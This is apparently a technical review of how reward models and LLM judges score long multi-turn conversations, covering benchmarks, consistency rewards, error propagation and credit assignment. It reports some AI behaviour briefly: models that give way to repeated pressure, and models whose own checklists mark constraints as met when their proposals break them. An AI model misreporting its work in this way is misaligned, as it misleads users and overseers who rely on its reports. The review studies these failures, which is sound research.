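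| Length of the text | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 74.9 | 53.9 | 61.4 | 57.9 |
| 8,000 tokens | 59.7 | 48.2 | 57.1 | 49.0 |
| 16,000 tokens | 44.5 | 34.9 | 59.6 | 57.5 |
| 32,000 tokens | 32.8 | 23.4 | 64.2 | 56.5 |
| 64,000 tokens | 45.7 | 44.8 | 69.8 | 64.7 |
| 128,000 tokens | 36.5 | 25.2 | 80.8 | 80.9 |

Llama-3.3-70B, one of the four judges that fell below 50% at 4,000 tokens in the first experiment, gets 74.9% here at the same length. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro do best on the longest inputs. Extra length is unlikely to make judging easier, so the mix of tasks probably explains the higher scores. Across the whole benchmark, single-document questions make up 119 of the 265 items at 128,000 tokens but only 17 of roughly 445 at 4,000. About a quarter of the items at 4,000 tokens concern safety. Label errors may also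 affect the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels on only 37% of code pairs and 38% of safety pairs, and it is unclear whether it failed to give readable verdicts or reasonably disagreed with the automatic labels.

The texts in these experiments are also documents rather than conversations. A judge can find the relevant passage in a legal report and rely on it, but a user who states a budget early in a conversation may change it later. The judges also date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are a better guide to how a test of length can mislead than to what current judges can do.

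### More turns

A test with many turns but short inputs gave a different result. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is built from 118 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured form of counselling, with six sessions each. Its 13,893 prompts contain a summary of the earlier sessions, a summary of the current session so far, and the latest exchanges. In each pair of replies, the better one is the counsellor's from the original case. An AI model wrote the worse one, with instructions to include a subtle fault chosen from 21 kinds of bad experience that therapy clients report, such as a therapist who judges them or doesn't listen. Three licensed practitioners each compared 200 of the pairs and chose the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

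The top-ranked reward model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that outputs a score, was right on 86.5% of pairs and 67.0% of best-of-N items, where the original reply competes with four faulty ones. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, used as an LLM judge, did worse on pairs (78.0%) but had the highest best-of-N accuracy of any model (73.4%). Zhou and colleagues take the general drop from pairs to best-of-N as a sign that pairs overstate how well reward models work, but some of the drop is expected because the original reply must beat four others instead of one. A model that wins each comparison 86.5% of the time, with independent errors, would beat all four only 0.865⁴ = 56% of the time, so the top-ranked model's 67.0% is better than its result on pairs would suggest.

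The top model's average over the two kinds of item rose from 75.8% in the early sessions to 81.2% in the late ones. The other models followed no common trend. GPT-4o-mini's best-of-N accuracy was 62.3% in the first session and between 58.9% and 68.5% in the last three.

Three features of the test may explain why accuracy held up. The summaries keep the input short, so a sixth-session prompt covers many more turns than a first-session prompt without being much longer. They also list the client's core beliefs and past exercises, so the reward model doesn't have to search for them. And the faults are mostly visible in the reply itself. A reward model can recognise a judgemental remark from the latest exchange alone, but it would need the history to notice that a reply contradicts something the client said in session 2.

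The kinds of reply also change between sessions. Together, the three best LLM judges and the three best models that output a score averaged only about 65% accuracy on setting an agenda or defining goals for the therapy, but more than 76% on assigning homework. If goal-setting is more common at the start, accuracy would be higher in late sessions even for a reward model that ignored the history.

Another result hints that PRMB mostly measures general judgement. Zhou and colleagues used several reward models to pick the best of 16 counselling replies and measured how closely the picks resembled the original counsellor's words. The reward models' ranks on this task had a correlation of 0.70 with their ranks on PRMB and 0.63 with their ranks on RewardBench 2, a general test without any sessions. With so few reward models, the difference between the two correlations means little.

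Ye and colleagues' method for building Chinese dialogues would allow a cleaner test. They fix the correct answer and the scoring criteria, then insert from 5 to more than 40 irrelevant turns and check that these neither change nor reveal the answer. They used the dialogues to test assistants, but one could test a reward model by having it score the same good reply and the same faulty reply before and after the insertion. If the good reply's lead over the faulty one shrinks, the added turns are the cause. Comparing a few long insertions with many short ones of the same total length would then separate the effect of the number of turns from the effect of the number of tokens.

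### Recent judges on long dialogues

Several 2026 benchmarks use recent models to judge long dialogues. Most ask the judge about one requirement at a time and report how much judges agree. They usually measure this with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Ye and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro to judge whether a reply met a single requirement, given the dialogue and a note on borderline cases. Judging each requirement separately stops a good impression of one part of the reply from raising the marks for another. Kappa was 0.835 over 77,481 checks, but lower, at 0.77 to 0.79, for tasks that depend on the latest value of something, on whether the conditions for acting have been met, or on what a distant reference means. Qwen 3.6 was 3 to 4 points more lenient than the other two judges, although all three ranked the assistants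 in nearly the same order.

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) had three judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, assess 200 replies from dialogues that began with a constraint and continued with distracting turns. The judges received the full dialogue and a statement of the constraint still in force, and their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.89.

High agreement between judges doesn't guarantee that they are right, since models that make the same mistakes would also agree. In both studies, the prompt tells the judge which requirement to check. A judge told to check for plants toxic to cats doesn't have to find the mention of the user's cat dozens of turns earlier. The results are therefore better evidence of how well judges check a requirement than of how well they find one.

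*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on replies that two strong models had written to either follow or break a constraint, such as a ban on pronouns. The judges classified 91.5% to 94.9% of the replies correctly. They caught at least 98% of the violations but recognised only 85% to 91% of the compliant replies. Some of these apparent mistakes may be faults in the replies, because the researchers checked only a subset by hand. The replies were all single-turn, whereas the benchmark consists of 50-turn conversations.

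Small errors of this kind add up when a reply has to pass several checks. GPT-oss-120B, the judge Canaverde and colleagues chose for their main experiments, accepted 88.3% of compliant replies. If its errors are independent, a reply that follows three constraints passes all three checks only 0.883³ = 69% of the time, so a perfect assistant would appear to fail nearly a third of its turns. The same error can't easily explain why compliance with a single constraint fell by 26% on average between turn 1 and turn 50, because the judge assesses each reply separately. Most likely, the assistants did become less compliant.

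LLM judges agree less with humans when scoring whole dialogues. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of assistants that use software tools over several turns, an LLM judge and human annotators reached a kappa of 0.68 on whether the assistant completed the task and 0.53 on five aspects of dialogue quality. Task completion and dialogue quality scores also ranked the assistants very differently, with a correlation of only 0.23. A developer who rewarded dialogue quality in this setting could easily favor assistants that complete fewer tasks.

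The main prompt in *RankJudge* states that the worse conversation contains exactly one problematic reply. A judge that finds the flaw with this warning might still miss it in real use, where it gets no such warning.

### Remedies and their costs

Summarising a long history takes the least computation, since the reward model then needs only one pass over a short input. But the summariser has to select what to keep without access to the user's later questions. In the dialogue by Ye and colleagues, the user reveals that she owns a cat only by remarking that her couch is covered in cat hair, a detail that a reasonable summary would leave out. PRMB gives every reward model summaries, so its results can't show how much information the summaries lose.

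Dropping the assistant's replies and keeping only the user's messages also shortens the input. When Ye and colleagues tried this on assistants, the assistants made fewer errors caused by outdated values in their earlier answers, but they were worse at keeping to a constraint that the user had mentioned in passing. A judge might show the same trade-off, although the experiment didn't test judges.

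Retrieval searches the full history after the request arrives and passes only the relevant turns to the judge. It adds a search for each reply, and the judge doesn't see any turns the search misses. A search for turns that resemble a request for flowers may miss a remark about a couch, and a search for the traveller's budget may return the 800 euros but not the later 1,000. The retrieval experiment in PRMB didn't test this, because it supplied outside knowledge about therapy rather than earlier parts of the conversation. That knowledge raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 2.1 points on pairs and 3.2 on best-of-N. Prompting the same judge to reason step by step lowered its best-of-N accuracy from 62.7% to 57.8%. Sun and colleagues found that more reasoning improved weak judges by a few points and the strongest hardly at all.

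Training a judge on long inputs removes the need to select parts of the conversation when using it. But reliable labels are hard to get, because even strong models make mistakes on very long texts. Tang, Ji and colleagues work around this problem.

1. They find the passages that matter for the question and discard the rest.
2. A strong model judges the answers from those passages alone.
3. They put the discarded text back until the input reaches the target length, up to 128,000 tokens, and train the judge to give the same verdict on the full input.
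4. In a second stage, several strong models score each answer separately. Training then favours explanations that fit the consensus score over explanations that don't, which targets the contradictions between explanation and verdict.

With this training, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy across the six lengths rose from 38.4% to 62.1%, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 61.1%. Most of the improvement came at the greater lengths. At 128,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 25.2% to 87.0%, but at 8,000 tokens it rose only from 48.2% to 51.8%, and the other three models trained this way also stayed below 56% at that length. A long conversation in plain text is more likely to be near 8,000 tokens than 128,000. Training each model took up to 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Qwen3-8B also lost 3.4 points on RewardBench, the mostly single-turn test, although the other three lost almost nothing. Standard ways of extending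 a model's input length reduce accuracy on short inputs more than this training does. For dialogues, the procedure would also need a first step that keeps a withdrawn constraint together with its withdrawal, since a strong model given only the old budget would label the pair wrongly.

Checking one requirement at a time has the best evidence on actual dialogues, but it is expensive. Ye and colleagues' figures work out to nearly seven checks per reply, or about 20 with three judges, and every check includes the dialogue. A reward model that outputs a number needs only one pass. For a sense of scale, judging OSReward's 1,019 runs once costs about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5. Reinforcement learning could easily use a million verdicts, which at those rates would cost about $98,000 and $44,000, respectively.

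Sun and colleagues reduced that cost by using the expensive judges only to make training data. They kept the runs on which several strong judges agreed and trained two smaller models on the verdicts. The larger one, with 35 billion parameters, reached 85.6% accuracy on the full benchmark and 62.7% on the deceptive runs. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 89.7% and 69.7%, but at a much higher price. A developer could do the same for conversations by running the requirement checks once on a large set of replies and training an ordinary reward model on the results. But the checks need a list of requirements, and ordinary conversations don't come with one. A model that writes the list has to read the whole history and notice details such as the cat hair on the couch.

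## Should a reply be rewarded for agreeing with what the assistant said earlier?

The history contains the assistant's own replies as well as details from the user, such as the cat hair and the budget. How to score the next reply depends partly on how far those earlier replies should constrain it. In the trip example, a good reply at turn 3 keeps the turn-1 agreement on diet and budget but drops the turn-2 claim that the museum opens on Mondays. A scorer that rewards any agreement with earlier replies will therefore wrongly reward repeating the museum claim.

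### What a reply can be consistent with

| What came earlier | Example | When a reply should depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| A constraint the user set | Vegetarian food, 800 euros | When the user changes or withdraws it |
| A promise by the assistant | It will keep a running total of her spending | When the user no longer wants it, or the assistant cannot keep it and says why |
| A factual claim by the assistant | The museum opens on Mondays | When it is false, or new evidence makes it doubtful |
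| An opinion of the assistant's | The cathedral is the best sight for a short visit | When the user gives a reason that bears on it |

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* separates one-off requests from standing constraints. A request for a Spanish restaurant ends once it is answered, but a request for only Spanish restaurants for the rest of the search sets a constraint, which the user can update by adding that French will do if there are none. In one experiment, the researchers reminded models of the constraint before they replied. The models enforced the old rule in 74.3% of cases when the reminder was out of date, and never when it was updated.

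When the assistant makes a promise, it owes the user either the promised thing or an explanation. If she picks trains and hotels that cost 790 euros, the assistant can no longer plan a day out within 800, and it should say so before it offers something more expensive. Some promises also rest on a mistake. If the assistant had also promised at turn 2 to put the museum on Monday morning, keeping that promise would send her there when it was closed.

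A factual claim is different because the museum's opening hours don't depend on what the assistant said about them. Opinions fall between promises and facts. If the user mentions a bad knee and the cathedral has 300 steps, recommending the river walk instead is good advice, and the reward model shouldn't penalise it as a contradiction. If the user only repeats the question more forcefully, the assistant has no such reason to change its view, although models often do. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, found that models which had first rejected every option in a medical question often went on to accept right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate.

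### A score that counts every contradiction

Consistency can also serve directly as a reward. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, worked with user simulators, language models that played a chat partner, a student or a patient in therapy. One of their measures, line-to-line consistency, checks each of the simulator's replies against every earlier one. An LLM judge J returns 1 if two replies are compatible and 0 if they conflict. For replies a₁ to a_T, the score is

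C = 1/(T − 1) · Σ min J(aᵢ, aₜ),

where the sum runs over the replies from t = 2 to T and the minimum over all earlier replies i < t. Because of the minimum, a reply that conflicts with a single earlier reply gets 0, however many others it agrees with.

The table applies the measure to the trip. The turn-2 reply about the museum is compatible with the turn-1 promise, so it always contributes 1, and only the turn-3 reply varies. The last row adds a plan that includes the street market and the bistro but doesn't mention the museum.

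| Reply at turn 3 | Fits turn 1 (diet, budget) | Fits turn 2 (museum open) | Minimum | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 |
| Closed museum | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 |
| Steakhouse | 0 | 1 | 0 | (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 |
| Silent change | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 |

The reply that repeats the error gets full marks, and the reply that corrects it gets the same score as the one that breaks the promise about food. A policy could also earn full marks by leaving the museum out, and the user would still believe that it opens on Mondays.

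The correction keeps lowering the score in later turns. If the conversation continues for two more turns and the assistant mentions in both that the museum is closed on Mondays, each of those replies also conflicts with turn 2, and the score falls to (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1/4, while an assistant that sticks to the wrong hours for all five turns scores 1.

For a simulated user, scores that reward agreement with earlier turns are mostly what a developer wants. A simulated patient has no condition beyond its written description, so nothing outside the text can show that an earlier line was wrong. The usual fault is inconsistency. Abdulhai and colleagues note that simulated patients with depression may become cheerful after a single turn of therapy, which makes them useless for training a therapist model.

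Abdulhai and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on their consistency measures reduced inconsistency by over 55%. The reward was prompt-to-line consistency, which compares each reply with the written description instead of with earlier replies. This measure rose by 58.5% for the chat partner, 37.6% for the patient and 20.6% for the student, so the 55% figure seems to describe the best of the three. Line-to-line consistency had less room to improve because it was already 0.9 or higher before training in seven of the nine combinations of model and task.

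The experiments therefore show that reinforcement learning can make a model stick to a description. They don't show how rewarding line-to-line consistency would affect an assistant. Abdulhai and colleagues warn that their approach may penalise justified shifts in tone or perspective, since real people change their minds.

### How an early error spreads

Rewarding agreement would strengthen assistants' existing tendency to stick to what they said earlier. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems whose conditions arrived over several turns. In some conversations the user added conditions one at a time, and in others the user gave wrong values first and corrected them later. The study kept only problems that the model usually solved when it got all the information at once. GPT-4o traced roughly 70% to 90% of the wrong final answers to the model's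 earlier replies. This share would probably be lower in ordinary use, which includes problems the model couldn't solve anyway.

GPT-4o also rated how closely each final answer followed the reply before it. The ratings looked almost the same whether the conversation ended well or badly, so the models carried over good and bad reasoning alike.

A more direct test gives a model the same user messages with and without its own earlier replies. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, did this with 48 maths problems, each revealed over four to nine turns.

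| Model | Solved with its own replies in the history | Solved without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 of 48 | 43 of 48 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 41 of 48 | 46 of 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 48 | 17 of 48 |

The gap for Llama-4 Scout is small enough that it could be due to chance. Mistral-7B often kept asking for more information at the last turn, when it already had all of it. Removing the replies also shortens the input, so Şenol does not attribute the whole effect to their content.

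*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* examined how often GPT-5.2 carried over errors or habits from its earlier replies in real conversations. An LLM annotator found this in 104 of 729 turns, or 14.3%. In one example, the user asked for code that used a different method, and GPT-5.2 kept a setting from the old method, which caused a bug. The researchers then took the 96 flagged turns in the three most common categories, replaced every earlier assistant reply with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The annotator flagged none of the new replies.

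Length alone therefore doesn't explain the carried-over errors. However, part of the result follows from the test's design, since unrelated text contains no earlier error for the model to repeat. The model would probably also have avoided the error in some of the flagged turns on a second attempt with the original history.

Users can try to correct an error by prompting the model to reconsider, but this often fails. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) found that a GPT model kept its wrong answer in 72% to 77% of cases and a Phi model in 75% to 92%, depending on the type of question and how the user prompted them.

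Şenol's second experiment shows why signs of coherence are a poor warning of errors. In bookkeeping dialogues of 100 turns, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 over the first five turns to 0.08 over turns 81 to 100. Meanwhile, the similarity between repeated attempts at the same reply rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and a measure of contradictions between the steps of a reply fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. Unlike line-to-line consistency, both measures compare text within a single turn, but they have the same weakness, because a model that starts from a wrong balance can reason coherently from it every time.

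### Scoring as if the assistant had said nothing

If the assistant's replies can contaminate a history, a developer could leave them out of the scoring. Chen and colleagues built a reward on this idea. They merge the user's messages into one complete request u and measure how probable the reply is as an answer to that request:

R = π_ref(a | u)^(1/n),

where π_ref is again the starting model and n is the number of tokens in reply a. The exponent stops long replies from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. In the main version, the researchers add this reward to a check of the final answer. They report better results than with standard fine-tuning, including on types of problem the training had not covered.

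In the trip example, the merged request would contain the diet, the budget, the question about the museum and the request for a Monday plan. Without the wrong answer from turn 2, the model has less reason to schedule the museum for Monday, so the reply that sends the user to a closed museum should score lower. But the corrected reply opens by admitting a mistake, which is an unlikely response to a request that contains none, so a reply that changes the plan without mentioning the mistake would probably score higher. The merged request also leaves out anything the assistant promised, so a reply that forgets the running total would not be penalized.

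Sometimes the user's message makes no sense without the assistant's earlier reply. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* describes a user who asks for references and then says that the second one isn't working. A scorer without the references cannot check whether the next reply replaces the right one.

A result in the same paper suggests that judges may also favour continuity. GPT-5 rated replies written without the assistant's earlier messages slightly lower on quality than replies written with them when it saw the whole conversation, but often rated them about the same when it saw only the user's messages. It may have been rewarding replies for continuing what the assistant had already said, or it may have missed real faults, such as a fix to the wrong reference, when it couldn't see the earlier replies.

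### Coherent or correct

*PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a score meant to measure correctness measures coherence instead when the history contains an error. The study looked at agents that complete tasks by calling software tools, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. For each recorded run, GPT-4o-mini rewrote one earlier step into a plausible but wrong version, for example by misreading a tool's output or relying on an outdated value. The step to be scored stayed the same word for word, so any change in its score came from the history.

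The scores came from probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a step is correct. Some probes read the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. Others read attention features, which summarise how strongly the model draws on different parts of the text while it processes the step. Hidden-state probes scored higher than attention probes when the history was clean, but their scores fell sharply when it was contaminated, while those of attention probes fell less.

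Kim and colleagues suggest that hidden states mainly record whether a step fits what came before. After a clean history, a step that fits is usually also correct. After an error, a step that builds on the error fits well, while a step that repairs it doesn't. To separate fit from correctness, they tested probes on steps that were coherent but wrong and steps that were correct but contradicted the history. They measured how often each probe scored a random correct step above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. All three hidden-state probes scored at or below 0.5, and the attention probe scored well above it.

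According to the paper's main text, both kinds of step in this test set follow a contaminated history, but according to the appendix, the coherent but wrong steps follow a clean one. If the appendix is right, a probe could separate the two kinds by detecting whether the history contains an error, without judging the step. The comparison of matched histories doesn't have this problem.

PAIR, the reward model that Kim and colleagues built from these findings, works in two stages.

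1. A hidden-state probe gives a first score, s₁ = σ(w₁·v + b₁), where v is the hidden state of the step's last token and w₁ and b₁ are learned weights. The researchers then freeze this probe.
2. A second classifier combines the first score with the attention features f to give the final score, s₂ = σ(w₂·[f, s₁] + b₂). It trains on clean and contaminated histories together, so it can learn to keep the first score when the history is sound and to adjust it when there are signs of an error.

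On ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks, PAIR ranked a correct step above a wrong one 81% of the time, compared with 77% for a probe on the last token's hidden state. For kinds of error left out of PAIR's second-stage training, its figure fell by at most about three points.

The researchers then used the scores to train the agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed afterwards on ToolBench and on GTA, a smaller set of tasks.

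| Reward for the agent | GTA | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 18.5 | 38.8 |
| Hidden-state probe, last token | 13.7 | 38.4 |
| Attention probe, last layer | 21.5 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge of each step | 23.9 | 42.0 |
| PAIR score used directly | 23.0 | 41.5 |
| PAIR score with a bonus for beating the run's average so far | 24.9 | 45.0 |

The standard deviation between training runs was 2.5 to 6 points, so most of the gaps could be due to chance. PAIR's score, used directly, did about as well as the LLM judge with much less computation, and it did better than the judge only when the bonus was added.

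Kim and colleagues did not test ordinary reward models for dialogue, but their finding plausibly extends to them, because a typical reward model also computes its score from a language model's final hidden state. However, a probe reads a fixed network, whereas training a reward model adjusts the whole network to human preferences, which could teach it to value corrections. This can happen only if the training data contain errors to correct, and Anthropic's method of collecting helpfulness data tends to remove them.

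A developer could check whether a reward model favours agreement with an earlier error by changing the assistant's turn-2 answer and scoring the same two replies again. Suppose the model scores a Monday plan with the market 1.0 point above one with the museum when the assistant said at turn 2 that it didn't know the opening hours. If the market plan scores 0.3 points below the museum plan when the assistant gave the wrong hours instead, the error has shifted the comparison by 1.3 points towards the plan that agrees with it. Any constant that depends only on the conversation history cancels out, because each comparison is between two replies to the same history.

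### Repeating a promise and breaking it

A scorer can go wrong even when the earlier conversation contains no errors, because a reply can affirm an earlier promise and break it in the same message. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with five to eight firm constraints each. Over six turns, the user asked for a more novel proposal, a stronger design or an extra component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation, so its answer couldn't influence later turns.

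The models restated the briefs with about 97% accuracy, but their proposals still violated them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of runs that restated the constraints correctly but failed to meet at least one ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. In most of the failures Opus found, the proposal stretched a constraint rather than clearly breaking it, which helps explain why the two judges disagree so much. Human raters found an outright violation in 7.7% of proposals written in a single turn and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

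*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* found the same pattern in everyday instructions, such as a word limit or a persona. In 70 of 79 failures, the model could restate the rule it had broken when asked. One weak model accounted for 47 of the failures, but the other models could also restate the rule in 27 of their 32.

The models' own checklists didn't reveal stretched or broken constraints either. Kruthof asked the models to list the constraints with each final proposal. For the five commercial models, the judge found 282 cases in which a model stretched or broke a constraint. The checklist included the constraint in 229 of these cases, marked it as met in 223, and never noted a problem.

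In the trip, the steakhouse reply could end with a line confirming that the plan is vegetarian and costs under 800 euros. A judge that compares statements would find that this line agrees with turn 1. The judge has to look at the restaurant and add up the prices to notice the breach. Even then, it may be too lenient. In a sample of 486 constraints that both checked, Kruthof's human raters marked 61 as stretched or broken and the LLM judge marked 26.

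### A rule for the scorer

These cases suggest a rule under which agreement with an earlier reply earns nothing by itself.

1. The reply must meet every constraint that the user still wants, whatever the assistant's earlier replies did.
2. The scorer judges a factual claim by whether it is true. If an earlier claim was wrong and the user may be relying on it, the reply has to say so as well as get it right.
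3. The reply must keep a promise that still stands. If the assistant can't keep it, or the promise rested on an error, the reply has to explain this instead of dropping the promise silently.
4. The reply may change an opinion if it gives a reason that bears on the matter.

Under this rule, only the corrected reply passes. The closed-museum reply repeats a false claim, the steakhouse reply breaks a promise and a constraint, and the silent change leaves the user with wrong information. The silent change harms her less than the closed-museum reply does, so a scorer that gives more grades than pass and fail should rank it second.

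To apply the rule, a scorer needs an up-to-date list of the user's requirements and the assistant's promises. It should take the requirements from the user's own words, because the assistant may have misread them. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes a user who wants a flight that leaves no earlier than 6 p.m. and an assistant that notes the opposite. Every later suggestion matches the note and is therefore wrong.

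Their method, Loci, works out which of the assistant's readings is likely to be at fault once the user rejects a proposal. It considers each thing the user might have meant and weighs it by how well it fits the readings so far. The probability that a reading is wrong is the total weight of the possibilities it rules out:

cᵢ = Σ b(x), summed over every possibility x that reading i excludes,

where b(x) is the weight of x after the weights have been scaled to add up to 1.

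Suppose the assistant noted that the traveller eats no meat, which she said outright, and that her 800 euros include the train fare, which it guessed. It gives the diet reading a 0.99 probability of being right and the budget reading 0.9, and she rejects a plan that fits both. We assume that the rejection means at least one reading is wrong and, for simplicity, that the chance of a misreading doesn't depend on what she meant. The weights are then 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 for only the budget reading being wrong, 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for only the diet reading, and 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 for both. Dividing by their total of 0.109 gives a probability of 0.92 that the budget reading is wrong and 0.09 that the diet reading is.

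Loci removes a reading if this probability is high, asks the user about it if the probability is moderate, and otherwise carries on. In conversations across four domains, it needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns to recover from a failure than the best alternative tested. It requires a manageable list of things the user might mean and a signal that something has gone wrong. During training, a scorer could use the same calculation to avoid rewarding replies for sticking to a misreading.

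A scorer usually can't check a factual claim from the conversation history alone. Nothing in the trip conversation shows that the museum closes on Mondays, so a scorer that makes the same mistake as the assistant would mark the correction as an error. The scorer must already have the correct answer or be able to look it up.

When the scorer is uncertain, it can give credit for caution. Suppose it assigns probability p to the earlier claim being wrong. A correction earns 1 point if the claim was wrong, a repetition earns 1 point if it was right, and a reply telling the user to check the hours before she goes earns 0.8 points either way. On average, the correction earns p and the repetition earns 1 − p, so the correction scores best when p is above 0.8, the repetition when p is below 0.2, and the advice to check in between.

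Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty in training data by planting the errors themselves, as Kim and colleagues did. If the user pastes the museum's timetable into turn 1, the evidence is in the conversation too. The assistant misreads the timetable at turn 2 in one version and reads it correctly in another. In the version with the error, the preferred reply at turn 3 corrects it. In the other version, the preferred reply keeps the right answer, and the rejected one apologises and changes it. Without this second kind of pair, a reward model could learn to prefer any reply that admits a mistake, and a policy trained on it would apologise for correct answers.

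## How can one verdict on a conversation be divided among its turns?

Planted errors and requirement checks give a developer a label for each reply. Often, though, the only judgement available covers the whole conversation, such as a star rating, a purchase or a solved task. Such a score does not show which replies led to it, so a developer who wants to train a policy on it has to decide how much of the score to assign to each reply. Researchers call this credit assignment.

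### Giving every turn the same credit

The simplest method copies the conversation's score to every turn. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, does this in its standard form. The policy holds several conversations from the same starting point, and conversation k gets the credit

A_k = (R_k − μ) / s,

where R_k is its score and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Every token the policy wrote in conversation k receives A_k. Training makes tokens with positive credit more likely and tokens with negative credit less likely.

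Suppose four trip conversations score 1, 1, 0 and 0, so that the credits are +1, +1, −1 and −1. In one of the successful conversations, the assistant gave the wrong museum hours at turn 2 and corrected them at turn 3. Both replies get +1, so training reinforces the mistake as strongly as the correction. In one of the failures, the assistant gave the right hours and then booked the steakhouse, and the right answer gets the same −1 as the booking. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes the same effect in agents, where one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

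Equal credit is still right on average. Suppose the policy gives the right and wrong museum answers equally often, and the conversation succeeds 90% of the time after the right one and 60% after the wrong one. The mean score is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43. After normalization, the wrong answer gets +0.58 in conversations that succeed and −1.73 in those that fail, an average of −0.35, so training eventually discourages it. But the credit varies so much between conversations that it takes about 40 with the wrong answer before the average is clearly below zero. Longer conversations usually require more, because each reply has less influence on the outcome.

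The model also learns nothing from equal credit when a whole group does equally well or badly, since every A_k is then zero. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026), this happened in 39% of the groups during training of a model with 8 billion parameters, and in 31% with a 14-billion-parameter model.

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of assigning credit on a two-turn task in which a model searches Wikipedia and then answers a question. With a reward for the final answer alone, training collapsed and the model got no answers right. Adding rewards for the search, with all rewards summed over the conversation, raised accuracy to 33%. Keeping the rewards separate by turn raised it to 50%. This last method compares several replies to the same history, so the number of conversations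 it needs grows exponentially with the number of turns. With four replies at each of ten turns, it would need 4⁹, or about 262,000, conversations. The methods below use evidence about each turn that is easier to collect.

### Fitting turn rewards that add up to the score

One approach assumes that each turn has a reward of its own and that the rewards add up to the conversation's score. A reward model r then learns the turn rewards by minimising the squared gap between the score and the sum:

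L_sum = E[ ( R − Σ r(hₜ, aₜ) )² ],

where hₜ is the history at turn t, aₜ is the reply, and the sum runs over all turns.

A single conversation cannot determine the split. If a conversation of four turns scores 4, the rewards (1, 1, 1, 1), (4, 0, 0, 0) and (10, −2, −2, −2) all fit perfectly. The data can settle the matter only if similar turns recur in different mixtures. Suppose that every turn either keeps a constraint, which is worth k, or makes an error, which is worth e. One conversation has three turns that keep a constraint and one error, and scores 4. Another has two of each and scores 0:

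3k + e = 4
2k + 2e = 0

The lower equation gives e = −k, so 2k = 4. Keeping a constraint is therefore worth 2, and an error costs 2.

Real scores are noisier. If another conversation with three good turns and one error scores only 2, no pair of values fits all three conversations. The best compromise is k = 1.5 and e = −1.5, which predicts 3 for both the conversation that scored 4 and the one that scored 2. The conversations also need to differ in their ratio of good turns to errors. If every conversation had three good turns for each error, the equations would be multiples of each other, and k = 1, e = 1, which gives an error the same value as a good turn, would fit as well as k = 2, e = −2.

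*Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to 1,656 recorded video conversations between people, which lasted 31 minutes on average. Afterwards the participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. A typical conversation had well over 100 turns, so computing the full sum would take a lot of computation. The researchers instead estimated it by random sampling, a technique from *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021). The fitted rewards predicted the ratings with an average squared error of 172, against 245 for always guessing the mean. However, the rewards hardly differed between turns. An utterance that made the listener look pleased got only 0.007 more than one that did not.

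### Adding the listener's reaction

Lee and colleagues' full method, GELI, uses the video to make the rewards less flat. A classifier labels the listener's face after each utterance, with fₜ = 1 for a positive expression and 0 otherwise, and the reward model minimises

λ · L_sum + (1 − λ) · E[ ( fₜ − r(hₜ, aₜ) )² ].

The reward model reads only text, so it has to learn which utterances tend to please a listener. The combined model's error on the ratings stayed low at 177, and the gap between utterances with and without a pleased listener rose to 0.063.

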